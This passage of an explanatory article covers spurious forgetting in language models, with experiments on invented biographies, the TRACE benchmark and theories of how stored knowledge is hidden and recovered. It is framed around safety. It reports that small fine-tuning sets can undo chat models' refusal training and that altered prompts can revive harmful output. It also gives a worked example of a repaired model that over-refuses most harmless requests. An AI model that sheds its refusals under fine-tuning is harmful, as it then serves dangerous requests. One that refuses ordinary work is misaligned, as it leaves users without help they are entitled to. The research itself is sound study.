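# Spurious forgetting in language models and the loss of safety training through fine-tuning

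## Safety training, fine-tuning and forgetting

Spurious forgetting is a drop in a model's performance on something it learned earlier, when the model still holds what it learned and a little retraining restores the performance. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) coined the term in their work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. It matters for AI safety because a chatbot can seem to forget to refuse dangerous requests. Developers put a lot of work into teaching models to refuse, and other people then train the same models further for their own purposes. Whether that later training erases the refusal behavior or only keeps the model from using it affects how easily anyone can restore it, and how far developers can rely on safety training once other people have the model.

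### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, usually billions of adjustable numbers, which are arranged in layers. Each layer transforms the numbers from the layer below and passes the result to the layer above. These intermediate numbers are the model's internal representations of the text.

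Training changes the weights in small moves called gradient steps. The training program measures the model's error on a batch of examples (the "loss"), works out for every weight which direction of change would reduce that error, and shifts the weight slightly that way. With $w$ for the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss on the current batch and $\eta$ for a small step size:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(w_{\text{old}})$$

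This update rule has no term for preserving what the model learned earlier. Each step adjusts the weights to improve performance on the current batch, which also changes how the model handles older material.

Pretraining comes first and takes by far the most steps. The model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. It absorbs many facts this way, but it only continues text, and it will continue a dangerous question about as readily as a harmless one. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes current practice as a chain of successive fine-tuning rounds. The developer usually does the safety training before release, and outsiders with access to the weights may then add rounds to adapt the model to a particular job.

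Refusal typically comes from two kinds of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains to reproduce example answers, and the example answer to a harmful request is a polite refusal. In preference training, the model produces several answers to a request, a human or another model judges which is better, and training makes answers of that sort more probable, often by reinforcement learning. The judge should prefer a refusal only when the request is harmful. Both methods use gradient steps to adjust the weights, generally the same weights that carry the model's other abilities. An ordinary language model has no separate refusal unit that a later user could leave unchanged while fine-tuning it.

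Two rates describe how well safety training worked. The attack success rate (ASR), which some papers call the jailbreak rate, is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Suppose a tester sends a model 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones, and the model answers 4 of the harmful ones and refuses 10 of the harmless ones. Its ASR is 2% and its over-refusal rate is 5%. After someone fine-tunes the model for another purpose, it answers 120 of the harmful requests, an ASR of 60%. A repair attempt lowers the ASR to 0%, but the repaired model also refuses 150 of the harmless requests, an over-refusal rate of 75%. It has learned to refuse most requests, which is much easier than learning to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Zheng and colleagues' safety score is 100% minus the jailbreak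 rate, so it doesn't measure over-refusal.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The worry that new training can destroy old learning goes back to the small neural networks of the 1980s. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published the classic demonstration in 1989, and French (1999), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, reviews it and the decade of work that followed. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it made no mistakes, then trained it on the sums that involve a two. Within one to five rounds of the new sums, accuracy on the old ones dropped from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right. People also forget when they learn new material that conflicts with old, but the loss was gradual in the human experiments McCloskey and Cohen used for comparison.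 They called the network's forgetting catastrophic interference, which is also known as catastrophic forgetting.

French traces forgetting to the same feature that makes such networks useful: one shared set of weights stores everything. This lets a network generalise from the examples it has seen to new ones, but it also means that new learning can disrupt anything learned earlier. He pictures the weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Learning the ones sums takes the network to a point that works for those sums. Learning the twos sums then moves it to another point, and nothing in the training requires that point to work for the ones sums. French notes that even a tiny network has "weight cliffs", places where a very short move ruins earlier learning.

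A finding from 1993 gave grounds for optimism about large models. A network that had first trained on a broad random sample from a well-structured domain suffered almost no catastrophic interference when it later learned new items from that domain. Language models get far more pretraining than networks did in 1993, but they still forget. Ung and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on pairs of tasks, one after the other, with the same number of examples for each, and then swapped the order. When questions that test for social bias came first and commonsense questions second, accuracy on the bias questions fell by about 47 percentage points. In the opposite order, accuracy on the commonsense questions fell by about 17 points. The model generally forgot safety-related tasks more than capability tasks, but there were exceptions. A task about responding gracefully to unsafe dialogue lost less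 than 5 points in every pairing. The experiments did not measure refusal, because Ung and colleagues deliberately started from a model without chat training so that refusals would not confuse the comparison.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is the historical source on the loss of refusals. It found that a handful of adversarial fine-tuning examples can undo a chat model's safety training, and that benign fine-tuning can also weaken it, though less.

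Research on spurious forgetting starts from that puzzling result. Zheng and colleagues say that safety training typically uses more than 100,000 examples, though they give no source for the figure, and they find it implausible that a few new examples could cancel all of that training. This intuition is reasonable but weaker than it looks, because the number of examples used to build a behaviour does not determine how many are needed to break it. The old arithmetic networks had dozens of passes through their first set of sums and lost most of them within five passes through the second. The speed of the collapse therefore does not show whether the learning is gone. To find out, researchers have to look for it in some way other than the test the model has just failed.

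### Looking for learning that does not show

The oldest such route is to teach the material again and see how long it takes. Hermann Ebbinghaus, the German psychologist who founded the experimental study of memory, worked this out on himself in 1879 and 1880. He learned series of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without error, waited, and then relearned them to the same standard. A person who cannot recite a list may still retain what Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), called "hidden but yet existent dispositions", and if so the second learning should take less work than the first. The proportion of work saved is the savings score. In the notation of Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, with $L$ for the original learning time and $L_t$ for the relearning time after a delay $t$:

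$$Q(t) = \frac{L - L_t}{L}$$

If a list took 25 repetitions to learn and 20 to relearn, the savings are 5/25, or 20%. Ebbinghaus still saved about a third of the work after a day and about a fifth after a month. Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, again with a single subject, and got a similar curve.

Savings scores can also mislead. People get faster at learning nonsense syllables in general, so relearning a list quickly may reflect practice at the task rather than memory of the list. Murre and Chessa also show that the score tracks the decline of the memory regardless of its initial strength, but only on the assumption that strength grows linearly with learning time. That assumption fits Ebbinghaus's data well, but it would be rash to assume it holds for a neural network.

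Psychologists applied the method to networks soon after catastrophic forgetting was named. In *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) rebuilt McCloskey and Cohen's network, trained it on the ones sums and then on the twos, and confirmed that its accuracy on the ones collapsed. They then retrained it on the ones sums mixed with the threes, which it had never seen. Accuracy on the "forgotten" ones sums rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five.

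Over those same first five passes, the network did about as well on the threes, which were new to it. It made significantly fewer errors on the ones only when measured over the first 25 passes. Neither set was harder for a fresh network trained on both from the beginning, so the advantage of the ones does seem to come from the earlier training. The savings were real, but much smaller than the leap from 12.5% to 97.5% suggests. Showing this required the threes, because fast recovery means little without knowing how fast a comparable learner with nothing to recover would have been.

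By 1993 savings had become a routine measure in the field. French reports in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* that every speaker at a workshop that year used it. Some tests find no savings. French's later review describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. The switch back was no faster than the first switch, which suggests that the 8-second lesson had erased the original one. French writes that later work on networks also found catastrophic forgetting that was not the "shallow" kind that quick retraining reverses.

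A second method examines a network's internal representations instead of retraining the network. The experimenter freezes the network, trains a linear probe (a very simple classifier that takes the representations as input) on labelled examples from the old task, and measures the probe's accuracy. Davari and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, illustrate the method's purpose with a thought experiment. If the numbers that feed a network's final layer were shuffled, the network's accuracy would collapse because the layer's weights would be applied to the wrong numbers. The shuffled numbers would still contain all the original information, and a probe could use it by learning the new order.

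In one test, an image classifier learned to sort one set of pictures and then a second set. Its accuracy on the first set fell from about 85% to about 63%, but the accuracy of a probe on the network's last block of layers fell by only 5.7 points. The network still held most of the information it needed for the first set, but in a form that its final layer could no longer use correctly.

The probe, however, is fully trained on the old task's labels, so a good score shows that the representations are useful for the old task, but not that they are left over from it. In another of the experiments, where the training data arrived as a stream, a network scored 18.6% on its first task just after learning it, and a probe scored 39.8% on the same task nine tasks later. The network cannot have remembered more than it learned, so some of the probe's score must come from the probe's own training or from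 generally useful features that the network learned along the way.

Kotha and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, tried a third approach, which involves no retraining. They hypothesised that a language model implicitly infers from the prompt which task it faces, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. An ability can then seem lost because the model treats the request as a different task. If so, a prompt that calls for the same ability but looks less like the fine-tuning data should bring the ability back, and for some abilities it did. This is cleaner evidence than fast relearning that the ability was still stored, because the weights stayed fixed and the model could not relearn anything. Changing the prompt also brought back harmful output from chatbots, which means safety training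 had hidden this unwanted behaviour in the same way that fine-tuning can hide useful abilities.

### Two meanings of alignment

Zheng and colleagues describe task performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and task alignment, which is a model's ability to apply what it knows to a given kind of task. A model may have learned somebody's date of birth from a sentence in its pretraining text and still fail to give it in reply to a question, until fine-tuning on questions and answers teaches it to respond in that form. This fine-tuning adds task alignment but no new fact about the person, and on this account later training can remove the task alignment while leaving the fact intact.

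Unlike task alignment, safety alignment is the tendency a model gains from safety training to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. Researchers use "alignment" for both, sometimes within a few lines. A model with excellent task alignment for chemistry questions but no safety alignment will competently answer dangerous chemistry questions too.

Zheng and colleagues treat a chat model that stops refusing as having lost task alignment but kept the underlying knowledge, which would explain why ten examples were enough to restore its refusals. But it is much less clear what the underlying knowledge is for refusal than for recalling a date of birth. Part of what a model needs in order to refuse, such as some grasp of which requests are dangerous, may well come from pretraining on ordinary text, in which case the model would have that part even without safety training.

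## The definition of spurious forgetting and the experiment behind it

Zheng and colleagues ran their main experiment on facts such as birthdays, about people who do not exist. They condense their account of task performance into a slogan:

$$\text{Task Performance} = \text{Task Alignment} + \text{Underlying Knowledge}$$

This equation is an informal picture and can't be used to calculate anything. The left side is a test score, but neither term on the right has a unit or a measuring procedure. Addition is also the wrong operation. A model that has read thousands of biographies but has never learned to answer questions has plenty of knowledge and no task alignment. It may well get almost every question wrong, but a sum would give it half marks. The two terms behave more like factors in a product, which is zero if either factor is zero.

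In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues make the problem worse by counting a fact as known if and only if the model can use it to answer a question. Taken literally, this equates knowledge with performance, so a model that stopped answering would also have stopped knowing, and spurious forgetting could never happen. The idea of spurious forgetting is meaningful only if there is a way to find out what a model knows while it is failing the test, and the experiment provides one.

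### Invented people

For *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) generated biographies of 100,000 imaginary people with randomly chosen details. Zheng and colleagues used the same method to generate 200,000 people. Each has a unique three-part name and six attributes: a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and the city where the employer is based. Each also has five short training biographies, with one sentence per attribute, in random order and with wording picked from 50 templates per attribute. For example, Curtis Chase Emley "recognizes his birth anniversary on May 28, 1952" in one biography and "entered life" on the same date in another.

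Because the people are invented, researchers can be sure which facts the model saw in pretraining and whether two tasks overlap, which they can't be with a real benchmark. There is also some reason to expect the results to carry over to larger models. According to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), earlier work established that relatively small models trained on these biographies store and use knowledge in a similar way to large ones.

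The model started from random weights and was first trained on the biographies of 100,000 people for 80,000 gradient steps. Task 0 then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about people from that group. These facts had all appeared in the biographies, so the model only had to learn to produce them in reply to a question. Task 1 used the same six questions about 20,000 people who had not appeared in the earlier training, so the model had to learn the facts from the answers themselves. After 62,500 steps of Task 1, it answered 99.9% of the new questions correctly.

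Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within the first 150 steps of training on Task 1, then slowly rose to about 20%. Each step used 48 questions, so those 150 steps covered 7,200 of the 120,000 questions in Task 1, or 6% of one pass.

These accuracies are based on the probability that the model gives to the first token (a word or part of a word) of the right answer. Some first tokens are easy to guess, because 115 of the 300 universities in the dataset begin with "University of" and a birthday can begin with only 12 months. A model that knew nothing about any individual could score about 8% by always favouring the most common first token, so an accuracy of 10% is very close to what guessing would achieve.

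The collapse is a little odd because Task 0 and Task 1 ask the same questions in the same format. The model cannot have forgotten how to answer a question about a birthday, since it was learning to do that for other people. It lost something more specific, something like the ability to retrieve the old facts from the old names. "Task alignment" is a slightly misleading name for this, since it suggests a skill that would work equally well for both groups. Zheng and colleagues argue that the two tasks produce different alignments, and they look for the difference in the model's weights and internal representations.

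### The recovery test

To find out whether the facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues took saved copies of the model from every stage of training. They fine-tuned each copy for one pass on half of the Task 0 data, then tested it on the people in the other half. They reasoned that its score should be close to zero if the model no longer held the facts about those people.

After this retraining, copies from the first 150 steps of Task 1 answered close to 100% of the questions about the held-out people correctly, including copies whose ordinary accuracy had fallen to about 10%. Copies from the end of Task 1 got 96%. The scoring was stricter than before, because the model had to produce the whole answer correctly and not just its first token. The paper's comparison of methods gives the same model a Task 0 accuracy of 11% at the end of Task 1 without this retraining. Whole-answer accuracy is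 the paper's default measure, so 11% is probably the fair figure to compare with the 96%.

The held-out people make this a strong test because the retraining data do not contain the answers about them. The program that created these people chose each birthday at random from 67,200 possible dates, so learning one person's birthday gives no information about anyone else's. The same is true of birth cities, universities, majors and employers. The employer's city is a partial exception because it depends on the employer. Retraining could teach the model that HP is in Palo Alto, but it would still need the fact that Emley worked for HP. The answers must therefore have been in the weights already.

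Older tests could not guarantee this, because Hetherington and Seidenberg retrained their network on the same sums they were testing, and a linear probe is trained on the old task's labels.

The design had a precedent in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), where a model first learned everyone's biography, then trained on questions about some of the people and was tested on the rest. It averaged 96.6% when pretraining included several biographies of each person, worded differently and with their sentences shuffled, but only 9.7% when there was a single biography of each. The second model had also read the facts, but may have stored them in a form that training on questions did not make retrievable. A low score on the recovery test therefore does not prove that a model lacks the facts, although a high score on people left out of the training questions shows that it has them.

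In their conference slides, Zheng and colleagues describe recovery with "a small amount of Task 0 data", but the experiment used half of Task 0. The paper's main text implies that Task 0 has questions about all 100,000 people, while an appendix puts the number at 50,000. Even on the lower figure, half of the data is 150,000 questions about 25,000 people, about twenty times the 7,200 questions that caused the collapse. The biography experiment is therefore very good evidence that the facts survived, but not that they come back quickly. The evidence for quick recovery comes chiefly from the chat model that relearned to refuse from ten examples.

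### When the effect appears

Zheng and colleagues varied the experiment to check whether the collapse depended on the set-up. It still occurred in a sequence of five tasks with 20,000 new people each, and when the second task had a different format, which required two facts in each answer. Large weight changes in the first few steps of fine-tuning might have caused the collapse, so they also tried two optimisers (the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes) and a range of learning rates. Lower learning rates delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. With the optimiser from the main experiment, it came after about 200 steps at the original learning rate and after about 1,000 steps at a tenth of that rate.

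In runs with 20, 200 or 2,000 new people per task, the effect was weak at the low end and grew with the number of people. Zheng and colleagues explain that a model trained on 100,000 biographies can learn a few more without large changes to its weights. That is plausible, but it fits poorly with their safety example, where ten examples were enough to stop a chat model from refusing. Twenty new people amount to 120 questions, and these did little damage. Either the two cases work differently or the content of the new data matters much more than its quantity. Either way, the biography model is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning a chat model's refusals can withstand.

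Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found further support for the central finding without recovery training. They trained models on similar biographies and then fine-tuned them only on new people. In some conditions, recall of the old facts collapsed and then partly returned while the training on new people continued. The old facts never reappeared in the data, so the models could not have relearned them.

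### The formal definition

Zheng and colleagues turn the experiment into a definition. Let $\mathcal{M}_A$ be a model that has learned task A from a dataset $\mathcal{D}_A$, and let $\mathcal{M}_B$ be the same model after fine-tuning on a dataset $\mathcal{D}_B$ for task B. The two datasets share no knowledge. Write $\mathcal{T}_A$ for the test of task A and $\ell$ for the loss on one test question $x$ with correct answer $y$. The model shows performance degradation if its expected loss on the old test has become much larger:

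$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{T}_A}\left[\ell(\mathcal{M}_B(x),y)\right] \gg \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{T}_A}\left[\ell(\mathcal{M}_A(x),y)\right]$$

The second condition brings in a recovery dataset, $\mathcal{D}_{A'}$, which has no knowledge in common with $\mathcal{D}_A$ or $\mathcal{D}_B$. Fine-tuning $\mathcal{M}_B$ on it gives a recovered model, $\mathcal{M}_{A'}$. The model $\mathcal{M}_B$ retains knowledge of task A if there exists a function $f$, with $\mathcal{M}_{A'} = f(\mathcal{M}_B)$, such that the recovered model does as well as the original:

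$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{T}_A}\left[\ell(\mathcal{M}_{A'}(x),y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{T}_A}\left[\ell(\mathcal{M}_A(x),y)\right]$$

Spurious forgetting occurs when a model's performance drops but it retains the underlying knowledge. In the biography experiment, $\mathcal{D}_A$ corresponds to the half of the Task 0 people used to test the model, $\mathcal{D}_{A'}$ to the half used to retrain it, and $\mathcal{D}_B$ to the new people in Task 1.

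These conditions concern only whether a score falls and can be restored. They don't include task alignment, so one can accept that a case of forgetting is spurious and still reject the slogan's explanation for it.

The equals sign is too strict. A model that recovers to 96% after starting near 100% has not regained its original loss, so by the letter of the definition the paper's own main result fails at the end of Task 1. A graded measure would serve better. With $a_0$ for accuracy before the new task, $a_1$ for accuracy after it and $a_r$ for accuracy after recovery training, the recovered share of the loss is

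$$\frac{a_r - a_1}{a_0 - a_1}$$

With values of 100%, 11% and 96%, the result is a little over 95%. Nearly all of the drop was a loss of access, and the remaining few points may be erosion.

The phrase "there exists a function" has the opposite fault, because on its own it allows almost any way of restoring performance. A function could discard $\mathcal{M}_B$ and return a saved copy of $\mathcal{M}_A$, which restores performance perfectly, or it could retrain the model on task A. If these counted, all forgetting would be spurious. The definition excludes them only by requiring that the recovered model come from fine-tuning on data with no shared knowledge, so it depends on what "shared knowledge" means. Zheng and colleagues specify this only for their own dataset, where a piece of knowledge is a link between a person and an attribute.

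For such facts, restricting the content of the recovery data is enough to prevent relearning, almost regardless of the amount of retraining. A million questions about other people would not reveal Emley's birthday. But suppose the old task is adding three-digit numbers, and the recovery data consist of sums that do not occur in the test. Those sums still teach addition, so a model that had completely lost the ability to add could relearn it from them and pass the test. The definition would then classify the loss as spurious.

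When the old task follows a rule, the test also needs a limit on retraining and a comparison with a similar model that never learned the task. If a model recovers its ability to add after a hundred sums, that is evidence that it retained the skill only when the comparison model needs many more. Ebbinghaus's savings score relies on the same logic, but the formal definition includes no such comparison. Refusal seems more like addition than like recalling a birthday, since examples of refusing one set of harmful requests plausibly teach a model to refuse others.

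A claim of spurious forgetting is also hard to refute under this definition. One failed attempt at recovery does not show that no suitable function exists, because other data or a longer run might have worked. Anyone making the claim should therefore specify which recovery data they used and how much, so that the claim can be proved wrong.

### A score that falls to zero and comes back

The other evidence in the paper comes from ordinary tasks, where these difficulties are real. *TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of eight very different tasks for testing how well models learn one task after another. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on the eight tasks in order and tested it after each one on all the tasks so far. The table below gives the scores on four of these tasks. In C-STANCE, the model identifies the stance that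 a Chinese social media post takes towards some target. In FOMC, the finance task, it decides whether a statement about monetary policy is hawkish (leaning towards higher interest rates) or dovish (leaning towards lower ones). ScienceQA consists of school science questions, and NumGLUE-cm of arithmetic problems.

| After training on | C-STANCE | FOMC (finance) | ScienceQA | NumGLUE-cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
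| 1. C-STANCE | 56.6% | | | |
| 2. FOMC | 37.9% | 71.3% | | |
| 3. Meeting summaries | 36.5% | 29.8% | | |
| 4. Code completion | 44.1% | 37.1% | | |
| 5. ScienceQA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.3% | |
| 6. NumGLUE-cm | 41.8% | 62.4% | 24.5% | 65.3% |
| 7. More arithmetic | 43.3% | 66.6% | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| 8. Text simplification | 45.9% | 56.4% | 23.9% | 27.2% |

The model's finance score fell from 71% to zero after it trained on science questions, then rose to 62% after it trained on arithmetic, with no finance data in between. Arithmetic problems don't teach a model to interpret central bankers' statements, so the model must still have had at least some of what it needed for the finance task when it scored zero.

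An exact zero is strange, though, because a model that had lost all understanding of finance would still get a fair number right by picking at random from the few labels. The zero probably results from how TRACE marks answers, which *SAE-FD* (2026) describes. For the finance and stance tasks, the model's output has to match the reference answer exactly. For ScienceQA, only the first character counts, the letter of the chosen option, which suggests that the answers usually continue after the letter. A model that carried this habit over from ScienceQA to the finance task would fail every time, even when it picked the right label. Both of the earlier tasks that require an exact match fell to zero together, while the scores for summarising meetings and completing code barely changed. The arithmetic task that came next also requires exact answers, so it would have trained the habit away.

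If that is right, the model may have kept nearly all its ability to interpret the finance statements even when its score was lowest, and a more lenient scoring method would have shown no collapse. Only the model's outputs from that stage could settle this. The 62% is also hard to interpret without Llama's score on the finance task before any of this training, because some of that 62% may reflect ability that the chat model had from the start and never lost.

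Models that handle images are also known to answer in the wrong format. *SEFE* (2025) distinguishes superficial forgetting, where the answer comes in the wrong form, from essential forgetting, where the ability itself has suffered. After training on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, one model answered "Maillot", an ImageNet category, to a question that called for a number. With a method that corrected the format, all the model's answers were of the right type, but some were still wrong, which made the essential forgetting easier to see.

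Sun, Yang and colleagues give cleaner evidence for hidden abilities in language models in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They restored performance on old tasks by changing only the input. One method supplied the model with part of a correct line of reasoning, which gives away some of the answer. The other added a meaningless suffix to the instructions, and that suffix could not have taught the model anything.

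Zheng and colleagues report that C-STANCE and NumGLUE-cm followed trends similar to the finance task. The comparison is fair for C-STANCE, which also recovered from zero, although never to its original 57%. NumGLUE-cm is much less similar, because it dropped from 65% to 21% and recovered only to 27%.

The ScienceQA score fell from 59% to about 24% after the next task and stayed there. Extra text after the answer letter cannot explain the drop, because the scoring ignores it. Guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so the model may still have been producing letters with little idea which one was correct. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the sequence with some of the bottom layers frozen, the finance score never dropped below 50%, but ScienceQA still ended at about 24%. We would expect these results if the model had really lost something.

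It still falls short of proof. The tasks after ScienceQA were two kinds of arithmetic and the simplification of news articles, none of which was likely to revive the skill of choosing between answers to a science question. The tasks after the finance task may have been more likely to revive the skill it needed. Finding out would require briefly retraining the model on science questions that are not in the test. Because science questions have ideas in common, the result would mean little without the same retraining on a copy of Llama that had not been trained on ScienceQA.

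## How stored knowledge becomes hidden and comes back

A recovery test can show that a model still holds facts it fails to give, but not what blocks them. Zheng and colleagues looked for the obstacle in the weights and internal representations of their biography model, and proposed a theory based on what they found. Palit and colleagues built a network so small that they could calculate each stage of the collapse. They then removed the suspected obstacle from larger models, and the facts returned. Their explanation therefore has much better support than Zheng and colleagues' theory, although it may not apply to Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

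### How the weights move

A loss landscape is French's space of weights with the loss added as a height above every point. It has too many dimensions to draw, so Zheng and colleagues plotted a flat slice through it. One axis is the direction in which the weights moved during the first 150 steps of Task 1 (the questions about new people), and the other is the direction in which they moved after that. During those 150 steps, the loss on Task 1 drops steeply while the loss on Task 0 climbs steeply, so at this point improving on one task worsens the other. The weights then change direction and move to a minimum for Task 1, while the loss on Task 0 dips a little and rises again.

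No weights on the slice work well for both tasks, but weights that do may exist elsewhere. When Zheng and colleagues mixed some of the old questions into the training data, the weights first moved in the same bad direction, then turned back towards values that worked fairly well for both tasks.

Zheng and colleagues also compared the weight changes matrix by matrix. A change to a weight matrix can alter the matrix's output only in certain directions. They extracted the main directions with singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate directions ranked by size. They then measured the average angle between the directions of one change and the space that another change occupies. An angle near zero means that the two changes act in nearly the same space, and an angle near 90 degrees means that they are nearly orthogonal, so they share almost no directions.

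Training on Task 0 changed the weights in nearly the same space as pretraining, except in the input embedding (the table that turns tokens into numbers). The first 150 steps of Task 1 stayed close to Task 0's space, but later steps moved into a very different one, especially in the bottom layers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the first 150 steps undo the task alignment the model gained in Task 0.

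These angles alone can't establish that the early steps undid the old alignment, because they have no sign. A change that strengthened the alignment would lie in the same space as one that reversed it. The evidence for undoing is that loss and accuracy both got much worse during those steps. The model also didn't move away from Task 0 in the same direction every time. Over ten repeated runs, the early changes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.4, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Random directions in so large a space would score close to 0, so the runs still had a good deal in common.

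The representations are harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues tracked their principal component, the direction in which they vary most. Representations shifted along it during Task 0, again between steps 100 and 150 of Task 1, and again from step 200 to the end. Yet they ended Task 1 almost where they had started it, so the shifts during that task seem to have cancelled out. Zheng and colleagues take this to suggest that the two task alignments are fundamentally compatible. But accuracy on the old people was still only 11% at the end, so at least part of what kept it low must lie outside the principal component.

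### The theory of orthogonal updates

Zheng and colleagues' theory concerns a stack of $L$ linear layers. Let the columns of $X^{l-1}$ be the representations that enter layer $l$. The layer passes them on and adds a correction:

$$X^l = (W^l + I)\,X^{l-1}$$

Here $W^l$ is the layer's weight matrix and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. Real language models also have attention and nonlinear steps, which the theory leaves out. Fine-tuning adds a change $\Delta W^l$ to each weight matrix, and Zheng and colleagues make three assumptions:

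$$\|W^l\| \le \delta, \qquad \|\Delta W^l\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad (W^l)^\top \Delta W^l = 0$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|$ measures how much a matrix can stretch a vector, so the weights and the changes are both small. The last condition is the important one. It means that whatever the change adds to a layer's output is at right angles to whatever the old weights add. To see why, take any combination $a$ of the old contributions, $W X a$, and multiply it by the new contribution, $\Delta W X$:

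$$(WXa)^\top (\Delta W X) = a^\top X^\top (W^\top \Delta W)\, X = 0$$

On this picture, the old contribution is still there in full beneath the new one, and reversing the shift would uncover it.

The shifts build up from layer to layer, and Zheng and colleagues bound the total at the top:

$$\|\tilde{X}^L - X^L\| \le L\,\varepsilon\,(1+\delta)^{L-1}\,\|X^0\|$$

Take a model with 32 layers, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Then $32 \times 0.001 \times 1.01^{31} \approx 0.044$, so fine-tuning moves the final representations by at most about 4.4% of the norm of the input. (The proof drops some very small terms. Keeping them changes the figure from 4.36% to 4.42%.)

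This bound doesn't show whether knowledge survives. Its proof uses only the sizes of the weights and the changes to them, not their directions, so it would also hold for an update that erased the facts. A shift of 4.4% might be harmless or ruinous, depending on its direction. The claim that the shift is nearly orthogonal to the principal component has a similar weakness. Zheng and colleagues prove that the overlap between the two is small, but a small shift has a small overlap with every direction.

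The orthogonality condition is also much stricter than it looks. If a square weight matrix has full rank, meaning that its outputs can point in every direction, any nonzero change to the matrix can satisfy the condition at best approximately.

In their conference slides, Zheng and colleagues explain the quick recovery by orthogonal updates. The biggest difficulty with this explanation is timing. Accuracy collapses in the first 150 steps, when the weights move within the space of Task 0, which itself lies close to the space of pretraining. The principal component also shifts during the collapse. The orthogonal updates come in later steps, especially in the bottom layers, after the damage has happened. They would better explain why the facts endure. The model trained on new people for another 62,000 steps after the collapse, and a recovery test still brought back 96% of the answers. This would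 make sense if most of those steps changed the weights in directions on which the old facts hardly depended.

Orthogonality doesn't guarantee good recall, either. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts one at a time to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In one version, they penalised overlap between successive updates. The penalty cut the already tiny overlap by more than half, but after twenty updates, accuracy on earlier facts was only 46.7%, compared with 44.4% without it. They measured overlap in the inputs that the updates respond to, which is one important sense of orthogonality, but Zheng and colleagues' condition concerns outputs, so the result doesn't refute their theory.

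### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Palit and colleagues pretrained a transformer (the type of network behind almost all language models) on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. They split the possible answers for each attribute in half between the groups, so a hometown that occurred in group A never occurred in group B. They then fine-tuned the model only on 500 new people.

When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both old groups declined slowly and steadily. When the new answers came only from B's half, recall of B was mostly unharmed, but recall of A went through three phases. It collapsed to 12% in about 50 steps, before the model had learned most of the new facts. It partly recovered as the model learned them. Then it declined again, slowly and permanently, to 29% after 1,200 steps. Palit and colleagues call this last phase erosion.

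That transformer had only attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. A version that also had feedforward layers, as ordinary language models do, did better. Its recall of A fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and then gradually declined to 75%.

To find out why, Palit and colleagues stripped the transformer down to an associative memory, a network that does nothing but match keys to values. The key stands for a question, such as where a certain person comes from, and the value is the answer. Each key is a mixture:

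$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The vector $\mu$ is the same for every fact, $e_i$ is random and specific to fact $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. In the biographies, the wording of a question about hometowns would supply the shared part and the person's name the individual part. The network multiplies the key by a matrix $W_1$ to get a hidden state, which is its internal representation of the fact. It then normalises the hidden state, scaling it to a fixed length. A second matrix, the readout, turns the result into a score for each possible answer, called a logit, and the network outputs the answer with the highest logit.

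This small network goes through the same three phases, provided that its keys share structure, the new answers are concentrated in one half of the vocabulary, and the network uses normalisation. If the keys share less structure, or the new answers come from the whole vocabulary, recall of the old facts declines gradually instead of collapsing. Without normalisation, recall collapses and never recovers.

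### Why the old facts move together

Let $\delta_b$ be the error of a new fact $b$, meaning the gradient of its loss with respect to its hidden state. Gradient descent moves the hidden state against this error by changing $W_1$ in proportion to $-\delta_b k_b^\top$, averaged over the $n$ new facts. But the network uses the same matrix for the old facts. The hidden state $h_a$ of an old fact $a$ therefore moves as well, at the rate

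$$\dot{h}_a = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (k_b^\top k_a)\,\delta_b$$

The term in brackets measures how much the two keys overlap. Their individual parts are random vectors with many dimensions, which are nearly always close to orthogonal, so almost all of the overlap comes from the shared part and is about $\alpha$. Putting $\alpha$ in place of each overlap leaves the average error $\bar{\delta}$:

$$\dot{h}_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

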